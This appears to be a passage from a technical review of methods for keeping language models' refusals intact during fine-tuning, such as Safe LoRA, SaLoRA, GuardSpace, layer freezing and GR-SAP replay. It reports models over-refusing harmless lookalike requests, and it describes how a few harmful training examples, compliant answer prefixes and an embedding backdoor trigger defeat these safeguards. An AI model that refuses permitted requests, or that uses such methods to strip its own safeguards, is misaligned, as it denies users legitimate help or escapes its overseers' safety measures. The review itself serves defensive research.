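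However, the correlation is poor evidence about refusals. It stayed at 0.995 in the same model whose rate of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. Correlation is also unaffected by any uniform shift or rescaling of the losses. If three harmful texts had losses of 6, 8 and 10 before training and 3, 4 and 5 after it, r would be exactly 1 even though the model now assigned all three much higher probability. A high r shows that the model still ranks the texts in nearly the same way, which could be true whether or not it refuses.

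The repair that Bach and colleagues built on this idea is more persuasive. It raises the loss on harmful examples while trying to leave the task alone, by changing the weights in the direction

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

where H describes how sharply the loss on the task curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse favours directions in which the task loss is nearly flat. The gradient came from only 50 harmful examples, though estimating the curvature took another 256. Harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's loss on Dolly rose only from 1.2 to 1.3.

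The restored refusals were less robust than the original ones. When Bach and colleagues started each Llama answer with four compliant tokens, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 47.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model 78.4% and the repaired model 63.0%. The repair brought back most of the ordinary refusals but only about half of the resistance to compliant openings that fine-tuning had removed.

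Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, looked for hidden refusals in two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. They first tried prompts designed to make models safer. The most effective one cut harmful answers on AdvBench from 29% to 1% in both models, but it also lowered their GSM8K scores by 11 points. Since a prompt could bring out the ability to refuse, the models still had that ability in some form.

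Li and colleagues then deleted weights that seemed important for reasoning. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, and deleted those that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning data but outside the top 30% on safety data. The models then gave clearly fewer harmful answers, whereas deleting a random 20% of weights had little effect. They conclude that training for reasoning had masked the models' refusals.

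That conclusion has two problems. First, the safety data came from AdvBench, which was also one of the two test sets, so the procedure protected the weights that mattered most for passing that test. Second, a model that has lost many of its reasoning weights may give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind. Counting refusals and scoring coherence would distinguish this from a true recovery.

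Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek did not build the R1-Distill models from safety-trained models. Any refusals they found may therefore have come from pretraining or from the reasoning data, since even base models refuse some harmful requests. The experiments show that these models can refuse more often than they usually do, but not that they once refused reliably and those refusals were later hidden.

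Their repair, SafeReAct, trains LoRA adapters on a few layers. On harmful prompts, it pulls the model's internal activity towards that of the pruned model, which also sees a reminder to avoid harmful content:

L_align = Σᵢ ‖ hᵢ(x) − hᵢ^pruned(x, reminder) ‖

where hᵢ is the activity at layer i. A second term keeps the activity on reasoning examples close to what it was. The method needs harmful prompts but no written refusals. Li and colleagues report that it made four reasoning models and a medical one much safer without harming their main abilities. Wang (2025), in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a talk on the same work, also reported little over-refusal.

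Repairs like these show that refusals are easy to restore, but they can also be easy to teach to a model that never had them. Bianchi and colleagues found that harm scores began to fall when they added only 100 safety examples to the training data of base models. These results don't compare a model that has lost its refusals with a similar one that never had them. If the first needed far fewer examples to refuse equally well, that would be good evidence that some of the original refusal training had survived.

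Some of the checkpoints in *Safety Offset Learning* may already be better evidence than the loss correlations. In several runs on the 3-billion-weight Llama model, harmful compliance rose early in training and then partly fell, although the training data contained no refusals. The simplest explanation is that the early steps suppressed the model's ability to refuse without removing it. In the runs where almost all the examples were reworded, refusals had not returned by step 1,000, but those results alone cannot show whether the ability was gone.

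## Limiting what the task adapter can change

Since even harmless training can weaken refusals, a developer may want to prevent the task adapter from changing whatever produces them. The methods in this section look for directions in the model's weights or activations that seem tied to safety, then limit how much the adapter can change the model along those directions. They too depend on the cooperation of whoever trains the adapter.

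### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct the adapter after training. They need no data, only the weights of a safety-trained model and of a version without that training. For an open model, these are usually the chat and base releases. For each adapted matrix they compute the difference

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

and the matrix that projects onto the directions in V:

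Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

They then apply Ĉ to the adapter's correction ΔW and measure the cosine similarity between the result and the original:

s = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖)

If s is below a threshold τ, ĈΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the correction stays as it was.

Suppose V is a single column, (0.6, 0.8), so that Ĉ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). A correction of (2, 1) projects to (1.2, 1.6). The similarity between the correction and its projection is 0.89, so with τ = 0.35 Safe LoRA keeps the correction. A correction of (4, −2) projects to (0.48, 0.64), with a similarity of only 0.18, so Safe LoRA replaces it with the projection, which is 82% shorter.

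The test gives a correction and its opposite the same similarity. A correction of (−0.6, −0.8) would exactly undo the safety training in this example, yet its similarity is 1, so Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged.

The exact formula also fails when V is square and invertible, because Ĉ is then the identity matrix and changes nothing. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2 are square, yet the exact version still cut the harm score of a maliciously trained model from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. The matrix they computed therefore can't have been the identity, perhaps because V was too close to singular to invert accurately.

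Safe LoRA's main experiments use a substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which was about 250 times faster to compute and gave slightly better scores. Unlike a true projection, it depends on the size of V. If V were (0.06, 0.08) in the example, the exact formula would give the same answer as before, but the substitute would make the projected correction ten times smaller. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit could therefore come from simply weakening the adapter.

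*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested this with a similar projection on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model refused nothing. Projecting every adapted matrix raised the refusal rate to 80–96% across two training set-ups and three seeds. Shrinking each correction to the size it had after projection, without changing its direction, raised the rate to 28–78%. The direction therefore matters, but shrinking alone accounts for a good part of the recovery. The threshold also matters, since with τ = 0.5 the model still refused at most 4% of the requests.

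Hsu and colleagues' own test on purely harmful data is consistent with this. Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 3.0% to 95.8% and lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 4.54. Projecting every adapted matrix brought the ASR back to 3.0% and the MT-Bench score to 6.34, almost exactly the starting values. One would expect this if the projection had nearly cancelled the adapter, which removes nothing useful when the adapter has learned only harmful behavior.

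A more demanding test used 1,000 dialogue summaries, with or without 100 harmful examples. Summaries were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. The attack success rate (ASR) was measured by phrase matching.

| Training | Llama-2-7B summaries | Llama-2-7B ASR | Llama-3-8B summaries | Llama-3-8B ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.0% | 3.0% | 28.7% | 6.4% |
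| Harmless data, LoRA | 49.6% | 9.7% | 49.0% | 7.3% |
| Harmless data, Safe LoRA | 51.0% | 3.9% | 47.6% | 7.0% |
| Harmful examples added, LoRA | 50.7% | 45.5% | 49.4% | 20.6% |
| Harmful examples added, Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 8.8% | 49.0% | 10.3% |
| Harmful and safety examples added, LoRA | 50.2% | 10.3% | 48.9% | 8.5% |

Here Safe LoRA kept the new skill and removed most of the harm. In Llama-2 it projected only seven of the 64 adapted matrices, so it can't have worked by cancelling the whole adapter. In Llama-3 it had to project about 35% of the matrices. But mixing ten of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into the training data did about as well on both models, as the last row shows.

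### SaLoRA

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, restrict the adapter while it trains. They don't need a base model, which some developers never release. Instead they run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the starting model and record the inputs X_h that reach each adapted matrix W. A singular value decomposition of the outputs WX_h gives the strongest output directions on this material. The top 32 become the columns of U, and the matrix

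C = I − UUᵀ

removes anything that lies along them. SaLoRA places C in front of the adapter and keeps it fixed. If B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values, the layer computes

(W − CB₀A₀ + CBA)x = Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x

so the model starts out unchanged, and training can then alter the layer's output only in directions perpendicular to U.

With U = (0.6, 0.8), C has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). The correction (4, −2) becomes (3.52, −2.64), and (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). Given the same direction, SaLoRA removes exactly the part of each vector that Safe LoRA would keep. The conflict is less stark than it looks, because the two methods get their directions from different places. Safe LoRA uses the weight changes that produced the chat model, on the assumption that further movement along them is safe. SaLoRA uses the layer's outputs on harmful prompts, which it is meant to preserve.

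The fixed matrix also makes the task harder to learn. Li and colleagues compensate by using the task data to choose the starting values, B₀ and A₀. SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on common-sense questions without this step, but with it Llama-2-7B averaged 62.9% on eight such tests, compared with 59.2% for LoRA at the same rank. The preparation took seven minutes, and training took about three hours. Developers can multiply C into B before saving the adapter, but they must also store the starting values, which doubles the file size.

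To test safety, Li and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on Alpaca for one epoch and had Llama Guard 3 judge answers to the 30% of AdvBench requests that they had not used to compute U:

| Starting model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
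| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

The figures are shares of harmful answers. SaLoRA prevented most of the damage to the Llama models and left Mistral safer than it had been at the start. The test somewhat overstates SaLoRA's benefit, because AdvBench is repetitive and the requests used to compute U resemble the held-out ones. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage on Llama-3.1 when they attached jailbreak suffixes to the requests. But all the training data in these experiments was harmless, and the safety tests did not include harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

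Protecting some directions doesn't guarantee a refusal, and neither does leaving the safety entries unchanged, as sparse LoRI does. Suppose later layers produce a refusal when the second coordinate of an output is larger than the first, and U protects only the second. Training can still change the output for a scam request from (1, 3) to (6, 3), and the model then complies.

### Harmful examples in the training data

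In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SaLoRA on data that contained harmful examples. They trained two small instruction-tuned models for one epoch on 5,000 examples, either all from Alpaca or including 250 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They counted refusals of 100 harmful requests by phrase matching.

| Refusals | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
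|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 100% |
| Harmless data, LoRA | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless data, SaLoRA | 99% | 99% |
| 5% harmful data, LoRA | 4% | 6% |
| 5% harmful data, SaLoRA | 16% | 12% |

The study concludes that SaLoRA maintains near-perfect safety under harmless fine-tuning. The figures don't really test that, because ordinary LoRA did no damage here for SaLoRA to prevent and in fact raised Llama's refusal rate by 13 points. SaLoRA gained only four more refusals out of 100 requests. Even if those four were the only requests on which the two methods differed, a split that one-sided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. It is also unclear whether the rise from 82% was an improvement, because the test did not measure whether the models also refused harmless requests more often.

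The results on contaminated data are easier to interpret. The ASR was 94% to 96% with LoRA and 84% to 88% with SaLoRA, so 250 harmful examples removed most of the model's refusals even with SaLoRA. A developer who read only the results on harmless data could wrongly conclude that SaLoRA protects refusals in general. A claim of protection is therefore incomplete without a description of the training data and a comparison in which unprotected training did lasting harm.

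Li, Liu and colleagues also tried Safe LoRA on adapters deliberately made harmful. In one case, they combined a harmful adapter that altered only the MLP layers with an ordinary task adapter on the attention layers. The Qwen model had refused at least 98% of the test prompts, but with the harmful adapter attached, its attack success rate (ASR) was about 90%. Safe LoRA lowered the ASR by no more than four percentage points. They suggest that safety training mainly changes the attention layers, so projecting the MLP corrections accomplishes little. This is a conjecture, but the main Safe LoRA experiments had adapted only attention matrices.

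In another case, an attacker hid a trigger in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The trigger made the model misclassify any text that contained it. Safe LoRA repairs only the adapter, and the trigger still worked at least 80% of the time in four of the six models and tasks tested.

### Blocking the adapter on harmful inputs

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, describe a method called GuardSpace that restricts which inputs the adapter responds to. It also starts with harmful prompts, from AdvBench for instance, and collects the inputs X that reach each matrix. The eigenvectors of XXᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero are directions that never occur in those inputs. With these as the columns of Q̂, the layer computes

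(W′ + BAP)x, where P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ

GuardSpace first splits each weight matrix into components by how much they affect the outputs on harmful prompts. It freezes the important components and uses the least important ones as the starting point for the adapter, whose matrices are B and A. W′ is the frozen remainder of the original weights. The adapter's input is multiplied by a matrix P, and Px is zero for any input x from the harmful prompts, so the adapter contributes nothing on those inputs, whatever values B and A have taken.

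In principle, GuardSpace offers a stronger guarantee than SaLoRA. SaLoRA lets a layer's output change on harmful prompts as long as the change avoids U, and later layers then take the altered output as input. If GuardSpace's adapters add nothing to any layer's output on those prompts, the model's whole computation on them stays the same.

The projection also weakens learning on harmless tasks, because harmful and harmless requests have a lot in common. For example, a mathematics problem might have the input (4, 0) and a harmful request (4, 1). P must cancel (4, 1), so it keeps only the perpendicular direction, and the mathematics problem becomes (0.24, −0.94). Its length drops from 4 to 0.97. The adapter can still learn from this, but the signal is much weaker. A wider range of harmful prompts adds to the problem by leaving fewer unused directions. Once the prompts contain more tokens than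 the matrix has input dimensions, there are usually no eigenvalues of exactly zero. The projector then has to treat small ones as zero, and the guarantee becomes approximate. In any case, there is no exact guarantee for harmful requests unlike those in the sample.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report good task results for GuardSpace. They compared it with AsFT, an earlier method that penalises changes along directions it identifies as harmful. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on school mathematics, GuardSpace had an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% for AsFT. Averaged over mathematics and two text-classification tasks, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 2.40% and an accuracy of 69.75%, compared with 8.13% and 67.87% for AsFT.

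### When the damage moves elsewhere

Another approach is to freeze the layers that matter most for refusing. Earlier research had traced the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to a group of middle layers, and a method called SPPFT freezes those layers during fine-tuning. Its developers tested it on ordinary instructions and on data with hidden triggers. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee and colleagues asked what happens when the training data is openly harmful and all the other layers can still change.

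They first located the damage. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on up to 100 harmful examples until the models stopped refusing. Then they ran each model's original and damaged versions on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's internal activity with the original's, for the prompt and for every token of the answer. If the model refused again, the layers above could still turn the original's activity into a refusal. The recovery point is the shallowest layer at which at least half of the recoverable refusals returned.

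In Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers run from 0 to 31, the recovery point was layer 15. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the harmful training on the layers above. The model had originally refused 92% to 96% of AdvBench requests, and it now refused at most 1%, just as it did when nothing was frozen. The recovery point had moved up to layer 27 or 28. They repeated this with other boundaries:

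| Frozen layers | Recovery point across three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15–18 |
| 0–17 | 27–28 |
| 0–23 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

The damage stayed near layer 15 while training could change the layers there, and moved well above it once training could no longer change them. In the other five models, freezing the layers up to the recovery point also left refusals at 3% or less, and the recovery point again moved above the frozen layers. The same happened in Llama with full fine-tuning. Freezing the middle layers that SPPFT's developers had published for four other models left refusals between 0% and 19%, which was no better overall than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

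Counting refusals slightly overstates the failure. Llama Guard 3 rated fewer answers unsafe when the chosen layers were frozen, and in OLMo-2-13B the rate fell from around 90% to between 23% and 63%. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these answers repeated the request and then said it was illegal or unethical. For the Llama model, however, Llama Guard 3 still rated about 90% of answers unsafe.

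Freezing did help when there were very few harmful examples. With five of them, Llama still refused 91% to 96% of requests if layers 0 to 17 were frozen and at most 5% if they were not. By 25 examples the protection had collapsed. Results were similar on a mixed dataset of 100 training examples. When five were harmful, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% of the time and still learned its task, but when 15 were harmful it refused only 8% to 14%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could therefore use freezing to protect against a few harmful examples included by accident, but not against a customer who can choose how many to include.

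A percentage of harmful data is hard to interpret because it can mean very different numbers of examples. Five per cent was five examples in these tests and 250 in the SaLoRA test by Li, Liu and colleagues, so SaLoRA's poor result doesn't show that it protects less well than freezing. Such comparisons would be possible if papers reported the number of harmful examples at which each method fails.

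Protecting a band of middle layers looks particularly weak. When Lee and colleagues left only the bottom four layers trainable, training on 100 harmful examples still cut refusals to 32% or less in all six models, and the guard model classified at least half the answers as unsafe. Freezing everything except the last layer or two preserved many refusals in the two OLMo models, but not in the other four.

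SaLoRA and GuardSpace restrict every matrix they adapt, so the damage from harmful training can't shift to an unrestricted layer, but it might shift to unrestricted directions within each matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 output directions, SaLoRA protects only 32, which may be why it stopped so little of the damage from 250 harmful examples. Testing this would require locating the damage after SaLoRA training, as Lee and colleagues did for frozen layers.

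Preserving the activity that distinguishes harmful requests may not be enough either. Li, Si and colleagues motivated SaLoRA with a simple classifier trained to recognise harmful material from the starting model's internal activity. Its accuracy fell by more than ten points after ordinary LoRA training and hardly at all after SaLoRA. Lee and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the original Llama model and applied it to the damaged one. A randomly chosen harmful prompt still scored higher than a harmless one 89% to 100% of the time, but the overall level of the scores had shifted, which put many prompts on the wrong side of the classifier's fixed cut-off. The damaged model had largely kept the information needed to recognise a harmful request, but that information no longer led to a refusal.

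## GR-SAP and the replay of self-generated safety data

Developers can keep training the model on refusals while it learns the new task, instead of limiting what the task adapter can change. In this method, called replay, they mix examples of the old behaviour into the new training data so that the model doesn't lose it. The best examples would probably be the ones that first taught the model to refuse, but developers seldom publish their safety data, even when they release the weights. One substitute is safety examples written by others, like those Bianchi and colleagues used. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) instead have the safety-trained model generate the examples.

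### Drawing the data out of the model

Fang and colleagues begin with a list of 38 kinds of harm, such as theft, cybercrime and animal abuse. For each one, they falsely tell the model that it has refused a specific request of that kind, and ask it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. They also write the start of the model's reply, up to the quotation mark where the request would begin, so the most likely continuation is a request that the model associates with refusing. They sample 512 continuations for each kind of harm, or 19,456 in total.

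Three filters then remove poor requests. The first discards the most and least predictable 5%, as measured by a small Qwen model's perplexity. The other two use embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. The second filter removes one of any two requests whose cosine similarity is above 0.85, and the third removes any request whose similarity to the name of its kind of harm is below 0.5.

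The model answers the requests as if a user had sent them, and the guard model WildGuard checks each answer. WildGuard usually labels fewer than 10% of the answers unsafe. In one such answer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. When an answer is unsafe, GR-SAP gives the model the request again, followed by "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." The resulting refusal replaces the unsafe answer. ThinkSafe's refusal steering works the same way, but GR-SAP uses it only on requests that the model first answered unsafely.

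Generating and processing the data takes about 13 minutes per model on one H100 GPU, and developers can reuse it for any number of tasks. In the main experiments, safety data made up 10% of the training examples. Half of the safety data came from "difficult" requests, which the model had first answered unsafely, provided there were enough of them. A run on GSM8K had 7,168 examples, of which about 717 were safety examples and the rest were mathematics problems.

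Fang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning but don't say whether they used LoRA or updated all the weights. Full fine-tuning is more likely, because their highest learning rate, 0.000002, was twice the rate Mou and colleagues used for full fine-tuning and a fifth of the rate Mou's group used for LoRA.

### Harm and task scores

Fang and colleagues trained each of four instruction-tuned models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, separately on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), sentence completion (HellaSwag), pronoun resolution (WinoGrande) and medical questions (MedQA), with three runs per task. The harm score is the share of answers that WildGuard labelled unsafe, averaged over test prompts from four safety datasets (BeaverTails, WildJailbreak, SafeRLHF and WildGuard's own). They used Aegis and BeaverTails as the public safety datasets for comparison.

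| Harm score | OLMo2 | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| Task data only | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| With Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| With BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| With original safety data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| With GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

All four models ended up safer with GR-SAP than before fine-tuning. Aegis did slightly better on Mistral but left OLMo2 less safe than task data alone did. BeaverTails harmed three of the models, even though Fang and colleagues had removed the answers labelled unsafe. They attribute the harm to noisy examples. But the comparison with public data doesn't isolate the benefit of self-generated answers, because only GR-SAP's data went through WildGuard and included extra examples of each model's own failures.

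With replay, average task accuracy was about 0.2 points lower than with plain fine-tuning for OLMo2, Llama3 and Qwen2.5. For Mistral it fell from 60.6% to 57.4%, mostly because of lower scores on WinoGrande (82.4% to 73.1%) and MedQA (56.9% to 52.7%). The WinoGrande scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points across the three runs, so the drop on that benchmark may reflect one bad run. Still, replay did not reliably preserve Mistral's task performance.

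Of the four models, only OLMo2 has published safety data, and GR-SAP did as well as that data. This was an easy test, since plain fine-tuning had raised OLMo2's harm score by only 0.35 points. Two of the four sets of test prompts came from the same collections as OLMo2's original safety data, which may be why its harm scores were so low throughout.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same two public datasets with LoRA. They trained rank-16 adapters on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. In some runs, they first had each model rewrite the supplied safe answers in its own words. Llama Guard 3 scored the models on HarmBench, HEx-PHI and DirectHarm4. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

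| Safety data | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, supplied answers | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, rewritten by the model | 12.2% | 20.7% | 39.9% |
| BeaverTails, supplied answers | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, rewritten by the model | 21.5% | 35.4% | 82.2% |

The models' own versions protected better than the BeaverTails answers but worse than the Aegis ones, so an answer in the model's own words is not always better. These runs tested only the wording of the answers, not GR-SAP's generated requests or its extra difficult examples.

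### Can generated data stand in for the original?

Fang and colleagues support their method with a theorem about the distance between the two datasets. Suppose the original safety data consist of requests drawn from a distribution D, with answers drawn from μ. The generated data have requests from D̂ and answers from the model's own distribution p. Then

KL(original ‖ generated) = KL(D ‖ D̂) + E_{x∼D} [ KL( μ(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ) ]

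where E stands for the average over requests in the original data. The first term measures how much the requests differ, and the second how much the answers differ.

Suppose the original requests are half about fraud and half about weapons, while the model generates 80% fraud requests and 20% weapons requests. The first term is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. The second term, counting only whether an answer is a refusal, is 0.07 if 99% of the original answers and 90% of the model's answers are refusals. It rises to 0.41 if only 63% of the model's answers are refusals.

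The formula is an identity, so it holds whether the generated data are good or bad, but the argument also needs both terms to be small. To justify this for the answers, Fang and colleagues cite the "strong representational power" of language models, which is an assumption about how well safety training worked. That assumption is hard to accept for Mistral, unless its original safety data were full of unsafe answers.

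MAUVE scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1, where 1 means that their distributions match. Compared with OLMo2's original safety data, GR-SAP's requests scored 0.455 and its answers 0.646, while three public datasets averaged 0.293 for requests and 0.244 for answers. GR-SAP is clearly the closest of these, but a score of 0.455 is not enough to show that the difference in requests is "minimal", as the paper claims. GR-SAP probably has fewer harmless requests that look harmful, because it prompts the model only for requests it would refuse, whereas OLMo2's original data include WildJailbreak, which has many such requests.

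A second theorem, taken from earlier work, bounds how much safety the model can lose. If r is the share of safety data in the mixture and λ = r/(1 − r), the bound has one term proportional to 1/λ and others that grow with the differences between the datasets. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts 1/λ from 9 to 2.3, which tightens the bound. In the experiments, however, harm usually rose with r. After training on GSM8K, Llama3's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% at r = 0.1 to 8.07% at r = 0.3. The theorem sets only an upper limit with unspecified constants, so these results don't contradict it, but they make it a poor guide to choosing r. Fang and colleagues suspect that too much generated data adds noise. Another possibility is that the difficult requests ran out, leaving mostly easy ones in the larger mixtures.

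### Replaying more than the model has learnt

A model that replays its own answers should, in principle, preserve its mistakes as well. Let p be the starting model's distribution and q that of the model in training. If p writes the targets, the average loss on a request x is

−Σ_y p(y|x) ln q(y|x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x) + KL(p ‖ q)

Training can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when q equals p. If the starting model complies with 37% of harmful requests, the replay loss is lowest when the trained model still complies with 37%.

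Yet Mistral's harm score fell from 37.25% before fine-tuning to 13.68% with GR-SAP, and Fang and colleagues conclude that the starting model's safety does not limit the method. Their tests of the separate processing steps show where the improvement comes from:

| Safety data in the mixture | OLMo2 | Llama3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Generated data, unprocessed | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| Requests filtered | 0.57% | 5.99% |
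| Requests filtered, unsafe answers removed | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| Requests filtered, unsafe answers rewritten | 0.50% | 0.58% |

Llama3 had started at 3.73%, so replaying its own answers preserved its safety only after WildGuard had found the bad ones and the model had rewritten them. The first theorem and the MAUVE scores both apply to the unprocessed data. For Llama3, then, nearly all of the protection came from processing that the theory does not cover. OLMo2 made so few mistakes that unprocessed data worked almost as well as processed data.

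Zhang and colleagues also found that all three of their models became safer when trained on harmful requests they had previously answered unsafely than when trained on ones they already refused. The researchers paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal.

The limit is therefore looser than it first appears, but GR-SAP still needs a model that can refuse when told to and can generate the kinds of request it handles badly. Qwen2.5 may have failed to generate such requests. Before fine-tuning, it answered 41.5% of WildJailbreak prompts unsafely and at most 6.5% of those in the other three sets. With GR-SAP its average was 10.70%, so its WildJailbreak rate must still have been about 35% or more, unless it got worse on the other sets. Many WildJailbreak prompts are disguised, and a model asked to recall a request it refused is unlikely to produce a disguise that works on it.

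Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, distinguish preserving old behaviour from teaching new refusals. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on programming, then summarising German text, then answering science questions. They merged each adapter before training the next. In every round they mixed 500 replay examples with 5,000 task examples. The replay examples came from WildJailbreak rather than from the model. They were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with helpful answers.

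The loss was

L = L_task + β L_replay + α MSE(z, z₀)

L_replay is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the supplied answers. The last term is the mean squared difference between the model's raw token scores, z, and those of the starting model, z₀, on the same text. Setting α or β to zero switches off one kind of replay. The table gives results after the third task, averaged over three task orders. "Hard" lookalikes are the most difficult ones in OR-Bench.

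| Model and replay | HarmBench ASR | XSTest lookalikes refused | Hard OR-Bench lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, starting model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Match starting model | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Train on supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, starting model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
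| Match starting model | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Train on supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Training the models to match their starting versions preserved their faults, so Mistral still tended to help with harmful requests and Llama still tended to refuse difficult harmless ones. Training on the supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, even though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had kept only harmful requests that the starting model already refused. Difficult requests in the training data may therefore be helpful but not essential.

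This form of replay also made Mistral refuse two thirds of the hard lookalikes, even though 30% of the replay examples showed it answering harmless requests. The problem did not show up in task scores. Mistral's programming score, for example, stayed between 53 and 54 with every kind of replay and without replay. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and GR-SAP is designed to train models to refuse borderline requests such as the one for the crime novel, so its low harm scores may also have come with over-refusal.

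### WildGuard and Llama Guard 3

WildGuard both selects the answers that GR-SAP rewrites and scores the trained models, which raises the same concern as Llama Guard 3's double role in ThinkSafe. Fang and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3 on the four models before fine-tuning:

| Guard model | OLMo2 | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
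| Llama Guard 3 | 0.56% | 2.70% | 12.87% | 23.60% |

The GR-SAP paper describes the two guards' trends as consistent and uses WildGuard because earlier studies had found it more reliable. Both guards rank the models in the same order, but on BeaverTails prompts WildGuard labelled 31.4% of Mistral's answers unsafe, while Llama Guard 3 labelled only 8.9%. The comparison covers only models before fine-tuning, so it can't establish whether results from Llama Guard 3 would have shown as large an improvement.

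### Repeated and hostile fine-tuning

Fang and colleagues trained each model on one harmless task at a time. They did not test training on several tasks in sequence or on data containing harmful answers.

The experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado suggest that the order in which a model learns tasks affects its safety. Without replay, all six possible orders of the three tasks left both models less safe than they were at the start. When Llama learned the science questions first, its ASR rose from 5.8% to 10.4%. When it learned them last, they raised its ASR from 30.4% to 43.3% in one order and to 52.1% in another. A task that seems almost harmless to a fresh model can do much more damage to one already trained on other tasks. With both kinds of replay in every round, the final ASR averaged 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama across the six orders.

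These models received safety examples in all three rounds, so the results don't show how long their refusals would last once replay stopped. Replay would stop if, for example, a hospital downloaded a model trained with GR-SAP and fine-tuned it only on medical questions. Someone who wants to remove the refusals can also leave out the safety data, or add harmful examples, which neither study tested.
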